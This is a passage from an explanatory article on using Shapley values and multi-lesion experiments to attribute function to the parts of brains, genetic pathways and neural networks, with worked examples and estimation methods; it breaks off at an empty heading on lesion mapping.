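| Independence | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 | −100 |
| Synergy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Mutual inhibition | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Two interchangeable pumps have the same shares as a nut and bolt, although either pump can do the job alone and the nut and bolt work only together. Only the interaction distinguishes the two pairs. It is negative for redundant parts under this formula, which counts what parts add. It would be positive if we counted what lesions take away, because losing both redundant parts reduces the outcome by more than the two separate losses combined.

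In a larger system, the interaction between two parts, i and j, also depends on which other parts are intact. MSA, the method Keinan and colleagues introduced, accounts for this by comparing three Shapley values. The first is the share of i and j when they are merged into a single part that is either wholly intact or wholly lesioned. The second is the share of i in a system without j, and the third is the share of j in a system without i.

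interaction of i and j = share of the merged part − share of i without j − share of j without i

If the two pumps are merged into one unit, the unit and the valve each need the other, so they divide 100 equally and the unit's share is 50. With pump B lesioned, pump A and the valve also divide 100 equally, so pump A's share is 50. Pump B's share is also 50 when pump A is lesioned. The interaction between the pumps is the unit's share minus these two individual shares, which is 50 − 50 − 50 = −50.

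Pump A and the valve, merged into one part, can deliver all 100 units by themselves and pump B adds nothing, so their merged share is 100. Pump A's share without the valve is 0. The valve's share without pump A is 50, because it then splits the outcome with pump B. The interaction is 100 − 0 − 50 = 50. Kaufman and colleagues would call this interaction "epistatic", a term from genetics, because pump A contributes nothing unless the valve is intact.

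MSA's measure agrees with the *Shapley interaction index*, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens derived from axioms in 1999. For two parts, the index is

I(i, j) = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition T that contains neither i nor j. The second bracket is the interaction between i and j while the parts in T are intact, and the index averages it over all the possible T. The two definitions agree because each of MSA's three Shapley values comes from a system with n − 1 parts. All three therefore give the same weight to the same coalition T, and subtracting them term by term produces the second bracket. Grabisch and Labreuche (2007), in *Derivative of functions over lattices*, state MSA's relation for pairs as one of the axioms behind the index.

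With three parts, the average has two equally weighted terms. The interaction between the pumps is 0 without the valve and −100 with it, so the average is −50. The interaction between pump A and the valve is 100 without pump B and 0 with it, so the average is 50. Both results match MSA. Because each result averages quite different situations, an interaction near zero does not prove that two parts are independent. The parts might help each other in some coalitions and interfere with each other in others.

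*An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) describes a way of reading the index that it attributes to Grabisch and Roubens. In this reading, the interaction between two parts is one part's share when the other is always present, minus its share when the other is always absent. Pump A's share is 0 when pump B always works and 50 when pump B is always broken, so the interaction is again −50.

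The Shapley interaction index also covers single parts and sets of three or more. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that for single parts it equals the Shapley value. The single parts thus already account for the whole outcome, and adding the interactions to them usually produces the wrong total. Two later indices avoid this by dividing v(N) − v(∅) among single parts and sets up to a chosen size. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, let each set below the maximum size keep only its own dividend, and spread the dividends of oversized sets over the sets of maximum size. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, instead choose the numbers that best approximate the whole coalition function. They estimate the score of each coalition by adding the numbers for the parts and sets inside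 it, require the estimate to be exact for the empty and the full coalition, and minimise the weighted squared error for the rest. With a maximum size of one, both indices reduce to the Shapley value. With a maximum size of two, the cooling system gives:

| | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pump A | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Pump B | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
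| Valve C | 66.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| A and B | −50 | −33.3 | −50 |
| A and C | 50 | 66.7 | 50 |
| B and C | 50 | 66.7 | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 100 | 100 |

The Shapley-Taylor numbers reproduce the score of each single part exactly but are off by 33.3 for the score of each pair. The Faith-Shap numbers are off by 16.7 for all six of those scores.

Tsai and colleagues argue that the Shapley-Taylor index leaves out what single parts do in larger groups. They give the example of eleven people on a task that needs at least two. Each person adds 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 units because its members might not cooperate. The Shapley-Taylor index gives every individual 0 and every pair +0.1, as if pairing people up helped. Faith-Shap gives every individual 0.95 and every pair −0.091, much closer to the example's 1 and −0.1. For sets below the maximum size, however, the Shapley-Taylor index is simple to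 interpret, because its values include nothing from larger sets. That may be more useful to someone who wants to know how a few parts behave without the others.

### What a negative share means

A part's share is negative if adding it lowers the outcome on average over all orders. Kaufman and colleagues found that a pair of worm neurons called ASH had a negative share in the task of reaching a chemical. But other experiments suggest that ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals, so the neurons may be useful to the animal even though they hinder this behaviour.

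A part can have a negative share and still be working correctly. In the toy network, the two routes through the middle unit have shares of −0.5 each because they subtract the product a×b, and the network would give the wrong answer without them. The outcome in that analysis is the size of the output. If it were the network's accuracy, the same routes could have positive shares.

Negative shares also make percentages awkward. In the toy network, each of the two direct routes has a share equal to 100% of the output, and the other two routes have a combined share of −100%, so the total is 100%.

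The average over orders can differ from the effect of a lesion in the intact system. In the game-playing network, Fakhar and Hilgetag found a negative share for one input neuron and traced it to a single connection. When they had lesioned neurons one at a time, two other neurons had seemed to hinder play.

A part's share and its contribution to the complete system can even have opposite signs. Suppose a hearing aid consists of an amplifier and a noise filter, and the outcome is how many words out of 100 the wearer understands. The wearer understands 50 words with neither part, 50 with only the filter, 30 with only the amplifier, and 60 with both. The amplifier does harm on its own because it makes the background noise louder. It lowers the score by 20 when it comes first and raises it by 10 when it comes second, so its share is the average, −5. Yet removing it from the complete hearing aid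 would lower the score by 10, so an engineer who removes every part with a negative share may make the system worse.

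## How are the shares estimated when there are too many combinations to test?

A system with n parts has 2ⁿ coalitions. With 50 parts that is about 10¹⁵, and a computer that measured a thousand coalitions a second would need more than 35,000 years to measure them all. Investigators therefore estimate the shares from a small selection of coalitions. If they know which parts act through which others, they can also skip any coalition that must give the same outcome as one already measured. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) develops this shortcut. The methods below don't require this knowledge.

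### Sampling random orders

The Shapley value is an average over orders, so a random sample of orders gives an estimate of it, much as a poll estimates a vote:

1. Put the parts in a random order.
2. Start with every part lesioned, restore the parts one at a time in that order, and measure the outcome after each step.
3. Credit each change in the outcome to the part just restored.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average each part's credits.

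Each order takes about one measurement per part, so 1,000 orders of 50 parts take about 50,000. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over repeated sampling. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the part's marginal contribution across orders, divided by the square root of the number of orders sampled.

The cooling system has only six orders, so it doesn't need sampling, but it shows how the error depends on sample size. Pump A's marginal contribution is 100 in one of the six orders and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is 37.3. Halving the standard error of the estimated share takes four times as many orders. A sample of 100 orders gives a standard error of 3.7, more than a fifth of the pump's true share of 16.7, and a sample of 1,000 gives 1.2.

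### Neuron Shapley

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) sampled orders on a much larger scale, using Inception-v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. The parts were the network's 17,216 filters, each responding to some pattern in the image, and the outcome was its accuracy. A single complete order would have taken 17,216 measurements, so Ghorbani and Zou added two shortcuts.

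The first was truncation. They went through each order backwards, removing filters from the intact network. Once about 10% of the filters were gone, the network could no longer classify images, and further removals made almost no difference. When accuracy fell below a threshold (their appendix gives 20% in one place and 10% in another), they gave the remaining filters zero credit for that order and started a new one. This avoided about 90% of the measurements.

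The second shortcut saved samples because the researchers wanted only to find the 100 filters with the largest shares, not to measure all 17,216 accurately. They kept a confidence interval for each filter's share and continued to sample only the filters whose interval still contained the hundredth-largest estimate. This is called a *multi-armed bandit* method, after the problem of a gambler choosing which slot machines to keep playing. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, it needed 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling needed, and the two methods ranked the filters almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 means the same ranking). The calculation for Inception-v3 took about 3,000 orders and ran for 21 hours on 100 machines.

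Removing the 10 filters with the largest shares cut the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 cut it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 filters chosen at random did not change it. When filters were chosen by *neuron conductance*, a rival method that uses gradients instead of lesions, it took about twice as many removals to reduce accuracy by the same amount.

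Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters with negative shares. They had trained SqueezeNet to tell men from women in photographs, and it did badly on black women. They calculated the filters' shares of the accuracy on a balanced set of faces, then removed the filters with the most negative shares. Accuracy for black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9% on faces they had not used to calculate the shares. They needed to test the effect of the removal because removing a part with a negative share does not always help, as in the hearing aid example.

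These removals are good evidence that the top filters matter to the network, but weaker evidence of how large the shares are. An accuracy of 74% divided among 17,216 filters gives an average share of about 0.004 percentage points, which is smaller than the algorithm's error tolerance of 0.01 points. The algorithm could pick out a few very large shares, but it couldn't reliably rank the thousands of filters in the middle.

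### Predicting the missing scores

Sampling orders requires the investigator to be able to make whatever lesion comes next, but biologists often have to work with lesions that somebody has already made. Kaufman and colleagues had measurements from their 21 yeast experiments and from only 31 of the 256 combinations of worm neurons. For each system, they trained a statistical model, the *predictor*, on the measurements, used it to fill in the rest of the table, and calculated the Shapley values from the completed table.

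To check the predictor, they hid one measured lesion at a time, trained on the others, and compared the prediction with the hidden score. The predictions explained 79.6% of the variance in the yeast data and between 65% and 80% in the worm data, depending on the chemical.

The shares can be more accurate than the predictions behind them. A part's share is a weighted sum of all the scores in the table. Each weight is small, and it is positive if the part is intact in that coalition and negative if it is lesioned, so random errors partly cancel. If there are eight parts and each of the 256 scores has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the error in each share has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A single-lesion effect is the difference between two of those scores, so its error would have a standard deviation of about 14 points.

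This argument depends on the predictor being unbiased, as Kaufman and colleagues point out. Errors still cancel if the predictor overestimates every score by the same amount, but overestimating mainly when a certain part is intact makes that part's share too high, and averaging does not correct this.

This can easily happen where there are no data. Suppose nobody has tested the cooling system with both pumps broken. The other six coalitions fit a simple rule, that the output is 100 if the valve works and 0 if it doesn't. A predictor that follows this rule gives the valve alone a score of 100, although the true score is 0. The valve's calculated share is 100 instead of 66.7, and each pump's is 0 instead of 16.7. The predictor would also pass the leave-one-out check perfectly, because none of the hidden lesions has both pumps broken. Data from stroke patients have many gaps of this kind, since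 nobody chose where the damage fell.

### Fitting all the shares at once

In a sampled order, each measurement affects the credit of only two parts, the one just restored and the next one. *KernelSHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses every measurement to estimate every share. It looks for one number xᵢ per part, such that the numbers of the parts in each coalition add up as nearly as possible to that coalition's score above the baseline. In symbols, it minimises

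Σ w(|S|) × [ Σ xᵢ − (v(S) − v(∅)) ]²

where the inner sum runs over the parts in S and the outer sum over all coalitions except the empty and the full one. The numbers for all the parts must add up to v(N) − v(∅). The weight for a coalition of s parts is

w(s) = 1 / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size.

With every coalition included, the solution is exactly the Shapley value. In the cooling system, each of the six coalitions of one or two parts has a weight of 1/6, and the best-fitting numbers are 16.7 for each pump and 66.7 for the valve. These numbers still fit the scores badly, since they imply that the two pumps deliver 33.3 without the valve, when they deliver nothing. The solution is exact despite the poor fit, so the method does not assume that the parts work independently. But when KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the coalitions, a poor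 fit makes the estimates less accurate.

The accuracy of the estimate also depends on which coalitions are sampled. KernelSHAP mostly draws very small and very large ones. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) proposed *Leverage SHAP*, which first picks a size, with every size equally likely, and then picks a random coalition of that size. They proved that for a given accuracy the number of measurements needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of parts, although the error still depends on how well a simple sum fits the scores. In their experiments, the error was about half that of the best version of KernelSHAP. Both methods also measure each coalition together with its complement, such as the valve alone and then the two pumps alone. In Leverage SHAP, this pairing alone cut the error by a factor of roughly four or more.

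Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, combined a predictor with random sampling. Their method relies on the additivity axiom. If f is the predictor, then

φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(f) + φᵢ(v − f)

One method uses a predictor whose Shapley values are quick to calculate exactly, such as a set of decision trees. It then uses measured coalitions to estimate the Shapley values of the predictor's errors, and adds the two sets of values. To keep the estimate unbiased, it corrects each predictor only with measurements not used to train it.

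This correction would account for the missing two-pump failures, as long as the investigator draws coalitions at random and every coalition has some chance of being drawn. It cannot correct for bias in a set of lesions caused by illness or accident.

Witter and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets, with 40 measurements per part. The error is the sum of the squared errors in the shares, divided by the sum of the squared true shares. The last column shows its square root, which is easier to interpret.

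| Method | Mean squared error, relative to the shares | Square root |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling random orders | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Decision trees with correction | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

The paper claims that its method's squared error is 11 times lower than that of random orders, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. The typical error in a share is therefore lower by a factor of about 3.3, 2.5 and 1.8. The gain over Leverage SHAP ranges from more than a hundredfold on one dataset to none on another. For the larger datasets, the model under study was itself a collection of decision trees, which probably favours a predictor of the same type. With few measurements, the tree version does worse than KernelSHAP.

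Several papers from 2026 report further gains. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interactions between parts to KernelSHAP's regression and reports better estimates. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, showed that the main error in many of these estimators has the same form and depends on which coalitions the investigator samples and how well a predictor, sometimes only an implicit one, matches the scores. Their method, EASE, uses a fifth of its measurements in a trial run to find which coalition sizes to sample more. On six real benchmarks, it had the lowest error over most of the range of numbers of measurements, but its lead was small on the three where a simple sum already fitted well.

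Other methods use the results so far to choose each new coalition. *ShaplEIG* (2026) is designed for cases where each measurement takes so many resources that only a few are possible. *ShapleyOG* (2026) aims to make the approach practical when measurements take fewer resources, and claims a lower average error than Leverage SHAP and the method of Witter and colleagues for the same total computing time. A laboratory that needs weeks to breed each new mutant might gain most from choosing its next knockout this way. But the published comparisons are mostly on the inputs of machine-learning models, where measurements are quick and exact, so the gains may not carry over to noisy biological experiments.

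### When has an estimate settled?

When orders are sampled, a 95% confidence interval normally extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. After 100 orders, the estimate of pump A's share would typically be 16.7 ± 7.3.

The usual interval can be badly wrong for a part that rarely receives credit. After ten orders, there is a 16% chance that pump A has received none, and the interval would then be 0 ± 0. More redundancy makes this worse. If the system had ten interchangeable pumps, each would receive credit in only one order out of 110, and a given pump would have a 40% chance of receiving none in 100 orders. The formula that Ghorbani and Zou used guards against this by adding a term for the largest credit a part could receive, but this widens pump A's interval after 100 orders to about ±19. Ghorbani and Zou found that their intervals were wider than necessary in practice.

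The estimated shares can add up to the right total and still be inaccurate. Sampling whole orders gives the correct total from the first order onwards, and KernelSHAP imposes it as a constraint.

A second check is to repeat the calculation with new random orders and see whether the ranking of the parts changes. Some changes are harmless. For example, the two pumps have equal shares, so which one ranks higher will keep changing however long the sampling goes on.

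If the ranks are stable, sampling more orders would probably change them little, but the scores may still be wrong. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, used a predictor to fill in the scores for eight regions in each half of the brain. A sample of 100 orders ranked the regions almost exactly as the full calculation did, with rank correlations of 0.98 on the left and 0.95 on the right. They then trained the predictor on the percentage of each region that was damaged, instead of on whether the region counted as damaged. The new ranking had almost nothing in common with the old one, with correlations of −0.21 and −0.05. Correlations across eight regions are imprecise, but the choice of training data mattered far more than the number of orders.

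Only new measurements can expose that kind of error. An investigator can leave some lesions out of the training data, predict their outcomes and compare the predictions with the measured results. These lesions should include combinations unlike those in the training data and coalitions of every size, because the Shapley value gives each size the same total weight. In the cooling system, one test of the valve alone would have shown that the predictor was wrong.

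## What have multi-lesion experiments found?

Fakhar and Hilgetag's Space Invaders player has 19 neurons and 51 connections, few enough to trace how a lesion changes its play. Twelve input neurons, labelled with negative numbers, receive a compressed version of two frames of the game. Six output neurons each stand for an action, and the dominant one determines the next move. An evolutionary algorithm set both the wiring and the connection strengths. The player scores 337 on average, against 1,652 for a human. When Fakhar and Hilgetag fed it random numbers instead of the game, its score fell to 175, so its play depends on what is on the screen.

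### The link that mattered more than its neuron

The experiments began with single lesions. Removing neuron 0, which cuts all 11 of its connections, made almost no difference. Yet the most damaging of these lesions cut only one of those connections, the link from neuron 0 back to itself.

They then ran MSA on the neurons and on the connections, sampling 1,000 random orders each time. Neuron 0 now had the largest share of any neuron, and its link to itself had the largest share of any connection. The link from input neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative share, although cutting it alone had changed little.

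Neuron 0 stands for "no action". Neuron −4 excites it, but neuron 0 also inhibits itself through a self-link, which normally keeps its activity low enough for other actions to be selected. Without the self-link, "no action" is selected instead, and the player stands still while the aliens shoot. Cutting the link from neuron −4 as well removes the excitation, and play recovers, much as a second lesion restored sight in Sprague's cats.

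A simplified version, with 100 for normal play and 0 for a frozen player, shows where the signs of the shares come from:

| Intact links | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Both | 100 |
| Self-link only | 100 |
| Link from −4 only | 0 |
| Neither | 100 |

The self-link adds 100 if the link from −4 is already there and nothing otherwise, so its share is 50. The link from −4 subtracts 100 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is −50. The interaction is +100. Fakhar and Hilgetag found that these two links had the strongest positive interaction in the network and took this to mean that the pair contributes far more together than separately. In the simplified table, though, the pair contributes nothing, and the interaction is positive only because the self-link prevents the harm that the link from −4 would do. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that the arrangement is wasteful, since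 evolution could have deleted the link from −4 instead.

This mechanism explains the shares of the two links better than it explains why neuron 0 ranks first. Removing neuron 0 also removes the link from neuron −4, so by this account removing it should be harmless whether or not neuron −4 is intact. Neuron 0's large share must come from coalitions in which other neurons are also missing, and this account does not cover those.

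There is good evidence about the links besides the shares. Recordings showed that after the self-link was cut, neuron 0 became overactive and the neuron for a commonly used action became less active. The double lesion restored the score, as the mechanism predicts.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Lesions that changed the correlations more also tended to lower the score more, but the changes were unrelated to the Shapley values. Checking the single-lesion ranking against these changes would therefore have made someone more confident in it, even though it put neuron 0 near the bottom.

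### Do the shares add up to 337?

Fakhar and Hilgetag state that the shares sum to 337, which is true only if v(∅), the network's score with every part lesioned, is zero. Kaufman and colleagues define v(∅) as zero, and *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) first subtracts v(∅) from every score. Fakhar and Hilgetag do neither, and they do not report v(∅).

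One of their controls suggests that the score with every connection cut is well above zero. They repeated the connection analysis on the network that received random numbers, which scored 175, and found no connection with a considerable share. If those shares add up to about zero, that network must still score about 175 with every connection cut. The network that receives the real game must then score the same with every connection cut, because no input can reach its outputs. Its shares would add up to about 162, so a share of 80 would be about half of the total.

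This is only a hint, since 51 shares of 3.4 points each would also look negligible but add up to 175 points. The ranking of the parts is the same either way.

### A formula for surviving ultraviolet light

In biological experiments, measuring the outcomes is harder, and most of the table may be missing. Kaufman and colleagues filled the gaps in their yeast data by prediction and kept only six dividends for the repair genes, checking that these six still predicted survival well. All six sets contain *RAD18*, so it can go outside the bracket:

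survival = RAD18 × (0.26 × REV3 + 0.17 × RAD24 + 0.12 × ELG1 + 0.20 × REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 × REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 × RAD24 × ELG1)

Each gene's name stands for 1 if the gene is intact and 0 if it is knocked out. With all the genes intact, the formula gives 1, the survival of normal yeast. Without *RAD24* it gives 0.26 + 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.53, and without both *REV3* and *ELG1* it gives 0.17. Kaufman and colleagues call each term a pathway because it is nonzero only if all its genes are intact. Genes in the same pathway need not produce proteins that touch each other.

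A biologist can read and dispute this formula, which is hard to do with 32 numbers. For example, the second DNA-copying enzyme that the team inferred from it may be the one that the gene *RAD30* codes for. Earlier experiments had shown that this enzyme depends on *RAD18*, as the formula would require. That evidence comes from outside the analysis, but a direct test would be to knock out *RAD30* as well as *REV3*. If the inference is right, survival should fall further.

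The worm analysis used less data, with measurements for only about an eighth of the combinations. The ASE pair of neurons had the largest share for all four chemicals. The original experimenters had reached the same conclusion from the same measurements, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The negative share of the ASH neurons has better support, from the separate experiments on toxic chemicals.

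Kaufman and colleagues also compared the neurons' shares across chemicals and found them very similar for cAMP and biotin. The shares for chlorine were quite different, although the original experimenters had thought it belonged with those two. This is a new claim about the worm, and it depends on 225 predicted scores, so it needs to be tested with new experiments.

In an artificial network, investigators can test every combination of parts if they keep the list of parts short. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a design that tests all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons in a language model. It also searches for minimal sets of neurons that each produce the effect but have no neurons in common, which a list of shares would not reveal. The design's weakness is how it selects the 12 neurons. Six have the strongest measured effects, and six have the next strongest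 estimated effects. Both criteria assess neurons one at a time, so the selection could miss a neuron with a perfect backup.

### Removing experts from a language model

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Shrey Dixit and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and calculated how much each of 200 neurons contributed to accuracy. They trained some networks with *regularization*, a penalty on large connection weights. L1 regularization penalises the weights' absolute size and tends to push many of them to almost zero, while L2 penalises their squares.

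They then removed either the 40 neurons with the largest shares or the other 160. With regularization, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 made no difference. Without regularization, removing the top 40 left accuracy at 50%, and removing the other 160 lowered it slightly. The two groups in the unregularized networks therefore overlap in what they can do, since the top 40 alone were nearly as accurate as the full network and the other 160 could still reach 50%. Regularization removed this overlap and made the networks depend on a few neurons.

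The same team applied MSA to the language model Mixtral-8x7B, which has 32 layers. Each layer contains eight sub-networks called *experts*, and the model uses two of them for each piece of text. The team treated all 256 experts as the parts and measured the model's performance on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. The calculation used 1,000 random orders and took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

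To test the ranking, Dixit and colleagues used a task that had played no part in calculating the shares, a set of school mathematics problems written in words. The intact model solved about 65% of them. They removed experts according to their shares in the arithmetic tasks:

| Experts removed | Accuracy on the word problems |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest-ranked expert | Rose slightly |
| 5 lowest-ranked | Fell by 4% on average |
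| 70 lowest-ranked | Fell by 14% |
| One top-ranked expert | Fell about as much as with the 70 lowest removed |
| 40 top-ranked | Fell to zero |

This is a better check than removing parts on the original task, because it shows that the ranking carries over to new problems. It doesn't show that the top 40 experts specialise in arithmetic, because the experts in the first six layers that mattered for one task mostly mattered for all of them. One expert in the first layer dominated in every domain, and removing it lowered average accuracy across the original tasks by 16%, from 87.8%. A model that has lost experts like that may fail at word problems because it can no longer process text properly. Removing the same 40 experts and testing the model on something unrelated to mathematics would help to show whether it had lost arithmetic in particular or a more general ability. Dixit and colleagues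 also compared the highest-ranked experts with the lowest-ranked ones, rather than with experts picked at random. Ghorbani and Zou had made the random comparison for image filters.

They took the small loss from removing 70 experts as a sign of redundancy, but it could equally mean that those experts do little for mathematics. A low Shapley value alone is not evidence of redundancy, because the Shapley value still divides credit for joint work among redundant parts.

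The team also analysed a network that generates pictures of faces, with its 1,987 filters as the parts. The outcome was the picture itself, so each filter had a share of every pixel. They grouped filters with similar contributions and removed whole groups. Removing a group that contributed to brown hair produced people with blond hair, and removing one that contributed to teeth produced smiles with closed lips. Each lesion changed the feature to which the removed filters had contributed, and the remaining filters produced a plausible alternative rather than a gap.

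### Active parts that do little, and quiet parts that do much

Recording a neuron is usually easier than lesioning it in thousands of combinations, so it would be convenient if active neurons also contributed most. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) tested this on a network of 36 units trained to continue a chaotic series of numbers. The connections among the units were random and fixed, and training set only the *readout weights*. The network multiplies each unit's activity by its readout weight and adds the results to give the output. The outcome was the output at each moment, so each unit's share was a curve over time that the researchers could compare directly with its activity.

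A unit's activity curve often looked nothing like its contribution curve. The activity of unit 32 was almost flat, staying between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution was large. Other units had very similar activity but very different contributions.

The readout weights explain part of this, because a faint signal has a large effect if the network multiplies it by a large weight. The unit with the largest weight had small changes in activity and large changes in contribution, and the unit with the smallest weight had the reverse. Fakhar and colleagues found the same pattern in 50 repetitions with different random seeds. But a unit's activity times its weight does not equal its Shapley value, because the units also influence one another, so a lesion changes what the remaining units do.

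The team's other checks are weaker. They point out that the contributions add up exactly to the output, but so does activity times weight when summed over the units, so this check can't show which is the right way to divide the output. They also ran the analysis without lesioning anything and got contributions of zero, which is a useful test of the software but not of the conclusion. The relation to the readout weights is more informative, because those weights come from training and not from the lesions.

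Connection weights are not a dependable substitute for lesions either. In the digit classifiers, Dixit and colleagues compared each neuron's share with the average size of its incoming and outgoing weights. The two were almost uncorrelated in unregularized networks with up to 50 neurons, but highly correlated in regularized networks, especially those trained with L1.

Conversely, Fakhar and colleagues cite a study of macaque monkeys in which researchers could read information about a task from brain regions that had no causal role in it. But an active part with no net effect may still have opposing effects on the outcome that cancel out.

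### Neurons, connections or paths?

To detect such cancellation, Liu and colleagues treated whole paths from input to output as the parts. Their toy network computes a + b − a×b. Suppose a is 1 and b is 2. Input a contributes 1 to the output along its direct path and −1, half of the product term, along its path through the middle unit. Its total contribution is therefore zero, although both paths affect the output.

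They found a similar case in a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. One neuron in the first layer was active for images of a 3 but hardly affected the score for "3". The neuron had 16,384 paths to that score, and the total increase from some paths almost cancelled the total decrease from the others. Each total was about as large as in cases where the neuron had a strong net effect on the score for another digit.

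Liu and colleagues obtained these numbers without lesions, by changing the input in small steps from a blank image to the real one and adding up how much each step altered the output through each path. The results equal the Shapley values in the toy network, but in general they need not.

An intervention is therefore an independent check. For all the paths with positive contributions, the researchers replaced the signal with the one the blank image would have produced, and measured the change in the output. They did the same for the negative paths, and for all the paths together. Across 100 combinations of the digit shown and the digit scored, the changes closely matched the predicted totals. The cancellation also persisted when they replaced the blank image with three other baselines. They had picked this neuron because its activity and contribution disagreed, so it is not typical. But cancellation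 was common across the whole first layer in three networks trained from different random seeds. It was about three times as strong among paths as among the neurons' outgoing connections.

A coarse part can therefore hide opposing effects, as neuron 0 did in the Space Invaders player. Choosing finer parts also causes problems because it greatly increases the number of coalitions, from about half a million for the player's 19 neurons to about two quadrillion for its 51 connections.

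Changing the list of parts also changes the Shapley values of parts that stay the same. In the cooling system, the valve's share is 50 if the two pumps count as one unit and 66.7 if they count separately. By contrast, the contributions that Liu and colleagues calculate for all the paths through a neuron add up exactly to the neuron's own contribution, so an investigator can split one neuron into its paths without changing the numbers for the other neurons in its layer.

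Liu and colleagues also argue that paths give a sparser description than connections or neurons. In a digit classifier with over a billion paths, fewer than 0.1% of the paths account for half of the output, compared with about 1% of the connections in a layer or close to 10% of its neurons. But 10% of a 128-neuron layer is about 13 neurons, while 0.1% of the paths is about 1.6 million, so the neurons still give the shorter explanation.

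## What goes wrong when brain damage is not random?

Neurologists cannot choose their patients' lesions, and most of their data come from strokes. A typical stroke blocks an artery and kills some of the tissue it supplies, so strokes tend to damage the same neighbouring regions together across patients.

The standard way to analyse such data is *lesion-symptom mapping*. The investigator divides the brain scans into small cubes called *voxels*, often about two millimetres across. For each voxel, a statistical test compares patients with and without damage there. If the patients with damage score significantly worse, the investigator adds the voxel to the map of tissue that the ability depends on. The method is *univariate*, meaning it tests each voxel separately, as if damage in one place were unrelated to damage anywhere else.

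Suppose an ability depends entirely on region A, and damage to either half of A lowers a patient's score from 100 to 40. Region B plays no role in the ability, but the same artery supplies both regions, and every stroke that damages A also damages B.

| Patients | Front half of A | Back half of A | B | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | damaged | intact | damaged | 40 |
| 3 and 4 | intact | damaged | damaged | 40 |
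| 5 | intact | intact | damaged | 100 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | intact | intact | intact | 100 |

The two patients with damage to the front half of A average 40 and the other six average 80, a difference of 40 points. The back half gives the same result. But the five patients with damage to B average 52 and the other three average 100, a difference of 48. B therefore looks more important than either half of A, even though the deficit comes from damage to A and not to B. This happens because patients 3 and 4 count as undamaged when the test is on the front half of A, although they score badly. The comparison group for B has no such patients, because every stroke that lowered the score also damaged B.

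Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, describe this mechanism and point out that larger studies do not remove it. More patients with the same patterns of damage would make the wrong answer more statistically significant, and a second research group would find the same wrong answer.

### How far the blame moves

Measuring the error requires knowing the true location, which nobody knows for real symptoms. Mah and colleagues therefore took scans of 581 stroke patients and invented the symptoms. For each of 90,469 voxels, they supposed that some ability depended on that voxel alone, marked patients as impaired if their stroke included it, and ran the standard mapping.

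On average, the centre of the mapped area was 15.7 mm from the true voxel, far enough to move a function into a different lobe. The errors consistently shifted locations in the cortex towards the white matter beneath it, and locations in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes towards the middle cerebral artery and its branches.

When an ability depended on one voxel, the mapped area at least always included that voxel, but such an ability is unrealistic. Mah and colleagues next used whole regions from the Brodmann map, a standard division of the cortex. Damage to a fifth of the chosen region caused a deficit 90% of the time. The average error was 15.9 mm, with a standard deviation of 17.6 mm, so the error was much larger for some regions than for others. Using the most significant voxel instead of the centre of the mapped area only reduced the average error to 15.2 mm.

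Mah and colleagues then turned to a real disagreement about which brain damage causes neglect of one side of space. Some researchers had linked neglect to one area in the frontal lobe and another in the parietal lobe, while a different lesion study had placed it in the superior temporal gyrus. Mah and colleagues assumed that damage to either the frontal or the parietal area was enough to cause neglect, and the standard mapping put the centre of the critical region in the superior temporal gyrus. The published location could therefore be an artefact of the method, though they acknowledge that this doesn't show the frontal and parietal areas are the true ones.

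A *multivariate* method, which considers damage to all the voxels together, found both areas from the same scans. Nachev (2014), in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, argues that the main reason to use such methods is the complicated structure of the lesions. He therefore considers them necessary even for someone looking for a single region, not just a refinement for people who study networks of regions.

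### A test with known answers

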